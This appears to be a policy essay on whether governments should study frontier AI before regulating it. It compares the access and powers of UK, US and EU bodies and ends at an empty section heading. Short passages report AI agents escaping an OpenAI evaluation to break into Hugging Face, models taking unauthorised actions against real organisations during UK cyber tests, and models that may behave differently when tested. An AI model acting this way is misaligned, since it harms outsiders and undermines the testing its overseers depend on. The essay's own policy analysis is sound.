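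Unlike Calo's commission, this path starts with binding rules, since a company that failed to report a training run would be breaking the law. But the early rules mainly give the government information, and officials can see what the reports contain before deciding whether to ask for more. Moving from one stage to the next is the difficult part, because rising capability and risk are supposed to prompt the move, and governments and companies have to argue each time about whether the rise is large enough. A government can also undo earlier steps. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and with it the American reporting duties that the path was meant to build on.

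### Reasons to learn first

Lawmakers who do not understand a technology can easily regulate the wrong thing. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars and defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which AI replaced the human operator in any way. Calo explains that this definition would have imposed heavy obligations on ordinary cars that brake automatically to avoid a crash. Ignorance can also make officials too lenient. The FDA approved robotic surgery by treating it as similar to keyhole surgery, and some critics thought it had moved too quickly. When a surgical robot malfunctions, the surgeons have to take over by hand, and the patient spends longer under anaesthetic.

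Nevada's mistake did little harm, however. Commentators pointed it out, and the state had replaced the definition by 2013, so legislators may have learned as much from writing the rule as they would have from a study. The argument from ignorance is stronger against rules whose mistakes would do more harm, such as a licensing system that makes every developer wait.

A government also can't acquire expertise on the day it needs it. When Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the US road-safety agency lacked the specialists to examine the software and asked NASA to do it. NASA cleared the software in 2011. Two years later, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash after an expert witness testified that the software was faulty. Calo argued that a government couldn't keep borrowing NASA's engineers as robots became common. Scherer makes the same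 point about agencies in general, quoting the legal scholar James Landis, who wrote in 1938 that expertise comes from working on one problem year-round, year after year. Legislators, by contrast, have to rely on short committee hearings and lobbyists.

Starting early does not guarantee good expertise. Scherer warns that when a technology is new, the people building it may be the only ones able to judge its risks, and companies can outbid the government for them. AI research has also changed direction repeatedly, so experts on today's systems may misjudge tomorrow's. The recent shift of progress from pre-training to post-training is a small example. The body would therefore have to keep studying AI after the government writes its rules.

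Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into legal requirements, but they would have the government require companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Private regulators could pay market salaries, which a public body often cannot. But a developer that chooses its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one, and officials would still need to know enough to recognise leniency. At the time, Hadfield had a post at OpenAI and Clark worked for Anthropic.

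Supporters of studying first also fear that early rules will be difficult to change. Legislators usually fix an agency's leadership and procedures in the law that creates it, partly to stop the agency from widening its own powers. Scherer concludes that an agency loses most of its flexibility once that law passes, which would be a particular problem in a field that keeps changing. A small advisory body commits the government to much less. If its early picture of the industry is wrong, it can revise its findings without new legislation.

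Industry opposition to regulation also grows over time. John Hickenlooper, then the Democratic governor of Colorado, took from Musk's speech the lesson that government should act well before problems appear. Once an industry is established, he told NPR in an interview republished by Spokane Public Radio, "everyone's got a self-interest" and a rule takes something away from somebody who already has it. Spending by AI companies and their investors on the 2026 elections supports his point. Creating the body early would help a little, because the staff and their knowledge would be in place when legislators were ready to act. But it would not help win the vote on the rules against companies that had grown richer during the study.

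Musk also expected people to accept regulation more readily once they knew more about AI. "Once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid," he told the governors, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. In 2023 he hoped that rules written after study and consultation would be "grudgingly accepted by the major players", as PYMNTS reports. A company may well fight a rule less if officials understand its business and have listened to its objections. OpenAI attributed its support for mandatory rules in 2026 to a jump in what its models could do. This fits the idea that people change their minds as they learn more, although OpenAI learned from its own work, not from a public study.

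Musk assumed he knew what the study would find. An honest study might reassure people, and Ducey could have supported one because he expected it to. People with opposite expectations can support the same proposal, which makes it easier to adopt than a binding rule. Agreeing to a study does not commit them to agreeing on the response, so a government that wants consent to last would do well to write down beforehand which findings would lead to which rules. Consultation also carries a risk, because a company that comments before officials have drafted anything has an early chance to set the agenda, the kind of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised most often.

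### The value of waiting

A simple calculation shows when it is better to study first. Suppose a government does not know whether a new kind of AI is dangerous. Without regulation, the technology would do harm *L* with probability *p* = 0.25, and otherwise none. A strict rule would prevent all the harm but would cost *S* = 30, perhaps in billions of dollars, in lost benefits and compliance. A study would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, but a share *d* of any harm would happen before the study finished. These numbers are illustrative.

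Imposing the rule now costs 30 whether or not the technology is dangerous. Never imposing it costs *pL* on average. If the government studies first and the technology proves harmless, the cost is zero, ignoring the study's budget. If the technology proves dangerous, people suffer a loss of *dL* during the study, and the government then imposes the rule at a cost of *S*. The average cost of studying first is therefore *p*(*dL* + *S*).

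| Harm if the technology is dangerous | Never regulate | Strict rule now | Study first, 5% of the harm occurs meanwhile | Study first, 20% occurs | Study first, 80% occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 100 | 25 | 30 | 8.75 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| *L* = 1,000 | 250 | 30 | 20 | 57.5 | 207.5 |

With *L* = 100, studying first costs 25*d* + 7.5, where *d* is the share of the harm that occurs in the meantime. That is less than the 30 for a rule now if *d* is below 0.9, and less than the 25 for never regulating if *d* is below 0.7. Studying first is therefore better than both if less than 70% of the harm occurs in the meantime. The government can take this time because the possible harm is only about three times the cost of preventing it.

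With *L* = 1,000, studying first costs 250*d* + 7.5, which is less than the 30 for an immediate strict rule only when *d* is below 0.09. If a tenth of the harm occurred during the study, the immediate rule would have been the better choice, despite a 75% chance that it was unnecessary. When the harm is this large, making it ten times larger cuts the share the government can tolerate during the study to a tenth, so at *L* = 10,000 that share is less than 1%.

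The two cases roughly match two groups in the debate. A government that expects moderate harm would do nothing if it had to decide at once, since 25 is less than 30, so a study makes it more likely to regulate. A government that fears a catastrophe would impose the rule at once, so a study delays it. Musk's description of AI as a threat to civilisation puts him in the second group. His proposal is consistent with that fear only if the study is fast or something limits the harm in the meantime. He did ask for insight quickly, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the race for AI development. A pause that everyone obeyed would make *d* close to zero, but it would also delay any benefits of that development.

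A government could also combine study with a cheap interim rule. If *L* = 1,000 and 12% of the harm would occur during the study, studying first costs 37.5 on average, more than the strict rule. An interim safeguard that cost 3 and halved the harm during the study would lower the total to 25.5, less than the strict rule. This is a reason to prefer Altman's combination of observation and early safeguards to pure study when the possible harm is very large.

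The calculation so far assumes that the study always finds the truth. With *L* = 1,000 and 5% of the harm occurring during the study, the average cost is 20 if the study is perfect. If the study missed a real danger one time in ten, and the government then never regulated, the average cost would rise to 43, which is worse than an immediate rule. With *L* = 100 and 20% of the harm occurring during the study, the same failure rate raises the average cost only from 12.5 to 13.75. Such errors are a serious worry for frontier models, which may behave differently when they detect a test.

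The case for studying first depends most on the assumption that a government cannot easily withdraw a rule. Suppose it could impose the strict rule now, study at the same time, and repeal the rule if the technology proved harmless, at only a fifth of the full cost, or 6. The average cost would then be 12, and studying first would be better only if *d* were below 0.18 when *L* = 100, or below 0.018 when *L* = 1,000. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker where legislators can reliably repeal a rule, for instance by giving it an expiry date. Scherer's worry about inflexible agencies supports both waiting and designing rules that expire.

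Nobody knows *p*, *L* or *d* in a real decision, but the calculation shows that the right way to resolve the "evidence dilemma" depends on how much harm occurs while officials learn. It can't show whether the study of AI has been fast enough in practice, which has to be judged from the record.

### Learning from caution or from use

The calculation assumes that learning comes from desk research while the industry carries on. Economists have asked whether a society learns more by holding back a technology or by using it, and two well-known models lead to different conclusions.

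Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse. In their model, society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. If the damage would rise in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because there would be more to lose. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly, which gives government a reason to intervene.

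Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this conclusion depends on how people learn about harms. If they learn mainly from real use, holding the technology back also delays what they learn. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, so regulators can respond to them. His case is stronger when people can stop using the technology if it proves harmful.

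More use can reveal faults that a small trial would miss. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses. A trial of 100 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial of 3,000 uses has about a 95% chance. The larger trial is worth running if each failure is a wrong answer that somebody can correct, but if a single failure could be a catastrophe, the trial would probably cause the catastrophe it was meant to detect.

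Gans's argument is therefore persuasive for ordinary faults in products that a developer can withdraw, but less so for open-weight models and the largest dangers. Much of the evidence about AI agents, including the breaches of 2026, did come from running them. But several of those breaches happened in tests, so developers can learn from running agents without selling them, and can still harm outsiders in the process. Both models concern the spread of a technology through the economy, so they are less useful for judging whether a developer should begin a training run.

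A regulator may not know how a company will learn about a technology's risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn. They found that a simple policy can achieve this by combining a fixed tax on risky research and development with a hard limit on experimentation. They compare this policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products within a regulator's limits.

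This result weakens the idea that study must come before any rule, because a regulator could set such limits while it was still ignorant and raise them later. In the example of the rare fault, a limit of 3,000 uses would probably expose the problem, with about three failures on average. For frontier models, the hard part would be deciding what to count. An evaluation in which agents can reach the internet may count as a single experiment but affect many outside organisations, so a limit on the number of experiments would protect outsiders only if the regulator also limited what each experiment could reach.

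## What powers does a study-first body need, judging by those that exist?

A study-first body can learn only from what it has access to, so the powers it needs depend on what it has to find out. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early attempt to say what governments need to find out about AI. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They thought that governments learned about AI too slowly, by consulting experts only occasionally. They proposed permanent teams inside government that would measure AI systems repeatedly, so that officials noticed when something changed.

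### What the body has to learn

Whittlestone and Clark based their proposal partly on a 2019 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. NIST examined more than 100 facial recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products. They also wanted officials to track computing power. The more computing power a developer uses to build a language model, the more good or harm the model can do, so knowing where the largest computing jobs run gives early warning of who will have the next powerful system.

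A footnote would limit governments to examining AI systems as an ordinary customer could, without privileged access to a company's internal intellectual property. Companies could hardly object to that limit, but it now excludes much of what officials need.

| What officials need to know | Why it matters | What an ordinary customer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | They give months of warning before a model exists | Nothing, unless the developer announces the run |
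| Capabilities | They determine what harm a model could do or help someone do | A good deal after release, but with the developer's safeguards switched on |
| Internal use | A model can harm outsiders before anyone can buy it | Almost nothing |
| Incidents | They expose faults that the tests missed | Only what the developer or a victim chooses to reveal |

Several public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union have tried to go further. The figures for the last three bodies in the next table cover all their work, most of which is unrelated to frontier models.

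| Body | Power to get information from developers | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers give access by agreement | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; developers give access by agreement | Probably a few dozen | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Could require reports under the 2023 executive order, until January 2025 | Several hundred | About $190 million in 2024 |
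| EU AI Office | Can require documents and access to models | More than 125 in 2025 | About €46.5 million to set it up |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can require written answers, with penalties for refusing | About 1,300 in 2024 | About $425 million in 2024 |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 because, according to its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments could develop effective rules for AI only if they came to understand it better. The paper also argued that only government should run some tests, because testing for threats to national security requires very sensitive knowledge.

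The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a start-up inside government, has its own budget and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before their release and reports that companies also give it privileged access to their development methods, which is more access than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. Its budget is only about a quarter of what a developer must spend on AI each year, on average, to count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

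A study-first body needs money for thorough tests because cheap ones can miss dangerous abilities. In July 2026 the institute warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model's skill at cyberattacks if they spend too little computing power on testing it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model succeeds at a difficult break-in on 2% of its attempts, 20 attempts have only a one-in-three chance of showing that it can do it, while 200 attempts have a 98% chance. If each attempt uses $500 of computing, the 200-attempt test costs $100,000, and a set of 50 such tests costs $5 million, which is half of what Congress allowed the American centre for all of 2024.

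The institute also has the government's attention. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. It said that companies were already using AI to help build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better versions of itself without people. The next day Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain has avoided the outcome Whittlestone and Clark feared, in which a government creates a measurement body with no real connection to the people who make decisions.

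The institute knows a lot about capabilities and something about internal use. It learns about planned training runs and incidents only if developers tell it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

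Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to the developer. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining some frontier models. By October 2026 the institute had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law requiring access would not have prevented this interruption, because an American company subject to both that law and the American ban would probably have obeyed its own government. A study-first body in a country without a frontier developer therefore needs an agreement with the developers' governments as well as a law.

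The British government has still not delivered the statute it promised in 2024, but ministers have begun to add powers to another bill. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to deal with incidents involving AI agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, responded that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

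Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would change. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill just because an energy company used its model. In another opinion piece, *Cyber security*, Miller complained that the clause does too little. He wrote that it lets government gather information once an incident has resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

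Both could be right if the clause gives ministers strong powers that only a narrow kind of event can trigger. Smith's complaint about the process is easier to assess, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" in countries that failed to monitor AI. Britain had monitored it for three years, so studying the technology did not ensure a carefully prepared law.

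### The American centre and the June 2026 order

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm.

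The centre needed no agreement with the developer to produce its best-known public result. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models performed worse overall and that agents built on them were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the centre could download and test them. A government can study the capabilities of open-weight models this way without anyone's permission, but only after their release.

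On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system that gives the government early access to the most capable models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the system covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence.

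Industry had some influence on the length of the window. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The shorter window makes the system more attractive to developers, but it gives testers only a third of the time in the May draft to find rare abilities in a new model.

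By September the administration had finished the framework but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose who took part. The clearest public evidence that the system works at all comes from Altman, who told Axios that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the system is. TechTarget, a technology publisher, doubted that a company selling to federal agencies, or bidding for their contracts, could freely decline.

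The order gives officials some insight into capabilities in one field, and into planned models if developers ask about them. It does not cover internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from an evaluation inside OpenAI, and a developer can run such an evaluation before it requests a review. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software weaknesses, but it does not require developers to report what their own models have done.

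### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required AI developers to report to the government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected their weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵, had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

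Among the American schemes, only the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have given officials notice of a training run before it began. It did not specifically cover internal use or later incidents. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had compelled developers to report, including on their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly controls exports, proposed collecting the information every quarter. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, so the burden on industry as a whole would have been small.

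Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. Congress had never voted on such a duty for AI developers, so President Trump could end the order on his own. He did so on his first day in office, before the bureau had finished its rule. A legislature that wants several years of comparable reports has to put the duty in a statute.

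### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five bodies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It must explain the purpose of each request and set a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a risk on a very large scale, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the programming interface or by deeper means, including the source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

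Developers must also notify the Office of models that cross the computing threshold and report serious incidents to it. The Office can therefore legally obtain three of the four kinds of knowledge. Information about the fourth, internal use, is harder to obtain. A recital in the Act, which guides courts on how to read it, excludes models that developers use only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research might argue that the Act did not apply.

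The Office's most visible result, a code of practice published in July 2025, came before the new powers, which are only a few months old. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Meta still has to answer the Commission's requests under the Act, whereas a purely voluntary system would have left officials with only what Meta chose to publish.

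The AI Office has struggled to match its staff to its powers. It employs lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and its work includes promoting the use of AI across Europe. If too few of its staff can judge a safety test, it will depend on outside experts to decide which documents to demand.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In such a case, the FTC can order companies to answer written questions for a general study, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. If it suspects a violation, it can demand documents and testimony. Neither power requires a new AI law.

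In January 2024 the FTC used its study power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments by the largest cloud companies in AI developers. A year later its staff reported that the investors had received rights such as a share of revenue, and that developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The companies had not made these facts public, so the study shows that compulsory questions can produce useful information. But frontier AI develops so quickly that an answer about a model's dangerous abilities could be out of date by the time the agency published it a year later.

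The FTC can ask about planned training runs, internal use and incidents, as long as the questions serve its legal purposes. It has no laboratory for testing frontier models, so it is poorly placed to check the answers. It could get a company's account of how agents escaped from an evaluation, and punish the company for misleading the public about the escape. But it would need help from NIST or the NSA to find out whether another escape could happen.

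### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access has so far produced more technical knowledge than compulsion has. The British institute began testing models without waiting for Parliament, and companies have shown it more than customers see. Developers may be more open when they expect help finding faults than when they expect a fine. But companies share only what they are comfortable sharing, and a body that sees only this may think it sees the whole industry.

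A voluntary scheme works better if the public knows who takes part. Customers and journalists can then ask why a developer stayed away, and a developer with a safe model has a reason to prove it. Under the American framework, neither side has to disclose participation, so a company can decline without the public knowing. Disclosure would make smaller developers more afraid of losing customers to reviewed models, but the government can ease that fear by offering a review to every developer that wants one.

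Smith cites GovAI research on how often companies delayed or withheld a model release compared with the United States. The figure was 7% for Britain and 11% for the EU, which she attributes to regulatory friction. Compulsory testing of frontier models can't explain the British delays, because Britain had no such requirement. Other laws or commercial decisions about which markets to enter first might explain them. The EU figure is better evidence for her point, though the AI Act is one of several European laws that a developer must consider.

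Planned training runs and incidents are the best candidates for mandatory reporting. Reports take developers little effort, officials can rarely discover the facts by other means, and a company with something to hide has the most reason not to volunteer them. Detailed testing depends more on cooperation, since a developer's engineers know how to get the best performance from their model. A government could leave testing to voluntary agreements but keep a legal power to demand access in reserve, so developers would know that refusing an agreement wouldn't keep the testers out.

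To learn about internal use, a study-first body also needs to hear from a laboratory's employees, who are most likely to notice a dangerous practice there. Former employees told the Commons committee about contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If staff could report to the body confidentially and with legal protection, it would learn things that no formal request to the company would reveal.

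### What to keep secret and what to publish

Developers will not hand over a model unless the body can protect it. The June 2026 order promises protection for intellectual property and precautions against theft by insiders. Nobody should expect a public body to publish dangerous results, such as a working method for attacking a hospital's computers.

Secrecy about the scheme itself is much harder to defend. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Without helping attackers much, a public body could publish its testing standards, which developers took part, how long the testers had, which kinds of danger they looked for and whether the developers fixed what they found.

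Publication also gives a body without legal powers some influence. Whittlestone and Clark describe Gender Shades, a 2018 study by two academics, which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type. IBM, one of the companies involved, updated its system, although the researchers' only power over it was to make their findings public.

The body should have to publish its findings whether or not ministers like them. Burnham asked for the institute's November letter to be public, and the letter supported his call for international action. A prime minister embarrassed by a similar letter would have no reason to ask for its publication. A law could require the body to publish its findings on a fixed schedule and to give reasons for whatever it leaves out.

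### Pay and independence

Leading developers offer good testers several times what the British and US governments do. The British institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for researchers in 2025, well above normal civil service pay, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. A public body can make up part of the difference with interesting work, access to unreleased models and a sense of public purpose, but it will probably lose many people after a few years.

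The institute recruited from the industry it studies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. The main reason to hire them is that they know what to look for. Any financial interests they keep in a developer matter more than where they once worked. A body can forbid its staff to hold shares in the companies they test and make them wait before they return to one.

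The government's own commercial plans can compromise independence too. In February 2025, the press release in which the UK government renamed the institute to stress security also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A government that hopes to build services on a company's model has a reason to prefer a reassuring test result. A separate unit handled the agreement, which helps, but the same ministers were responsible for that unit and the institute.

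Independence from ministers is harder to get right, because a body with too much of it will have little influence. Leung is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so she can take the institute's findings straight to Burnham, but her dual role makes it awkward for the institute to criticise his policy. In the United States, the administration changed the name and emphasis of the NIST centre without a new law, and President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A statute that set a fixed term for the director and several years of funding would not stop a determined government from interfering, but it would force it to do so openly.

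### Testing and enforcement in one body or two

The AI Office studies developers and helps enforce the law against them. The Commons committee recommends separating these roles in Britain. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. That regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or stop a release.

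Companies may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish them, but not if the institute passes everything it learns to the regulator. The law could let the regulator see final test results and anything that suggests immediate danger, while keeping informal discussions between developers and the institute confidential.

If the study body is separate from the regulator, however, both may ask a developer for the same documents, and the regulator may fail to act on a warning it does not understand. A small country may also struggle to find enough experts for both. The AI Office avoids these problems because the people who read a test result can ask for further documents themselves.

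The institute's own record is a strong reason to have a separate enforcer. During its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the models being tested took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. A body that runs dangerous experiments has to follow the same rules on containment and incident reporting as the developers, and it should not decide whether it broke them.

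## Does studying first produce rules in time?

A public body with good staff and legal access to developers can still finish its work too late. The most serious objection to studying AI before regulating it is that study delays the rules, either because governments are slow or because the industry wants them to be. Older industries provide examples of both kinds of delay, and a few cases in which study led to useful rules fairly quickly.

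### How a demand for evidence can postpone rules

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell base the objection on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. They agree that policy needs evidence, but object to demanding so much of it that government never starts. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance shows that a call for evidence can be a stalling tactic, although someone with honest doubts would use the same words.

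They also argue that the evidence on AI is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so researchers can miss subtle bias in a model that has learned to avoid open insults. A good record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A government that waits for evidence will therefore depend heavily on what the industry decides to study and publish.

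Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, like a requirement to put nutrition labels on food. Poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because officials learn about the industry through it. On this view, the first binding rules should be ones that produce evidence.

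The paper sets out 15 goals for such rules, beginning with a government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Nine more would require developers to document their work. They would register frontier models, describe each model's purpose and scale, assess its risks, have an outside party assess them too, and plan how to reduce them. They would also report on the model's use after release and describe their security, computing resources and procedures for shutting a model down. Officials would see these documents in full, the public would see edited versions, and courts could compare one company's records with its competitors'. The other goals include labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt incident reporting.

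Requiring written records matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to keep them. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design fault may help an opponent in court. If the law requires the record, and a judge may later compare it with a more careful competitor's, a company does better by fixing the fault than by keeping quiet about it.

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their goals in February 2025. The table counts the results.

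| Jurisdiction | Met in full | Met in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Britain, Canada and the United States had met only one goal, setting up an institute, so they were studying AI without any rule that would supply the institute with information. The counts include laws that had not yet taken effect, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Several American states have since adopted some of the measures, but the federal government has not.

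The authors answer two objections to their list. To the objection that it would burden developers, they reply that the added burden should be modest because leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. To the objection that it could lead to stricter rules, they reply that legislators would be acting on the evidence. The first reply is convincing for registration and incident reports but less so for outside assessments, which cost more and could delay a release. The second will not satisfy people who expect officials to misread what they learn. A developer could also comply with process rules by carefully documenting a dangerous project and then carry it out, a limit the authors do not dwell on.

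### What California learned from older industries

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, including Fei-Fei Li, to study how the state should govern AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the results in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any bill. They argued that evidence includes simulations, modelling and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, they noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage.

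Their first historical case is the internet. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974 alone. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they remained as the internet grew into a commercial network. The authors conclude that early design choices are hard to reverse.

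Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Tobacco companies had privately reached similar conclusions, but they hid them and paid for research that made the science look unsettled. Cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning in 1966, and the companies fought stronger proposals, including a skull and crossbones in South Dakota. Weak federal rules also overrode tougher state efforts. The main legal settlement came only in 1998.

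Energy companies had good forecasts too. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could rise by a quarter by 2000 and described melting ice caps and rising seas. The industry publicly stressed uncertainty for years afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence much earlier.

The warnings proved correct in all three cases, so the cases cannot show how often an early warning is wrong. In the tobacco and energy cases, companies had much of the evidence and kept it from officials, so these two cases are better arguments for compulsory disclosure than against study itself.

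Bommasani and Li had also helped to write the 2024 article on evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticised. They and their co-authors asked for strong evidence before governments make highly committal policy, and listed goals that their critics found too vague to act on. The California report is more specific. It recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that companies report harmful events. Casper and colleagues recommended similar first steps, although the two groups began far apart on how much evidence a strict rule needs.

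California also provides the best recent example of study leading to law. The final report appeared in June 2025, and in September, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which put most of the report's recommendations into law. This happened quickly partly because the long argument over SB 1047 had already educated legislators. SB 53 also postponed most of the hard questions about when a model is too dangerous to release.

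### Railroads, trusts and nanomaterials

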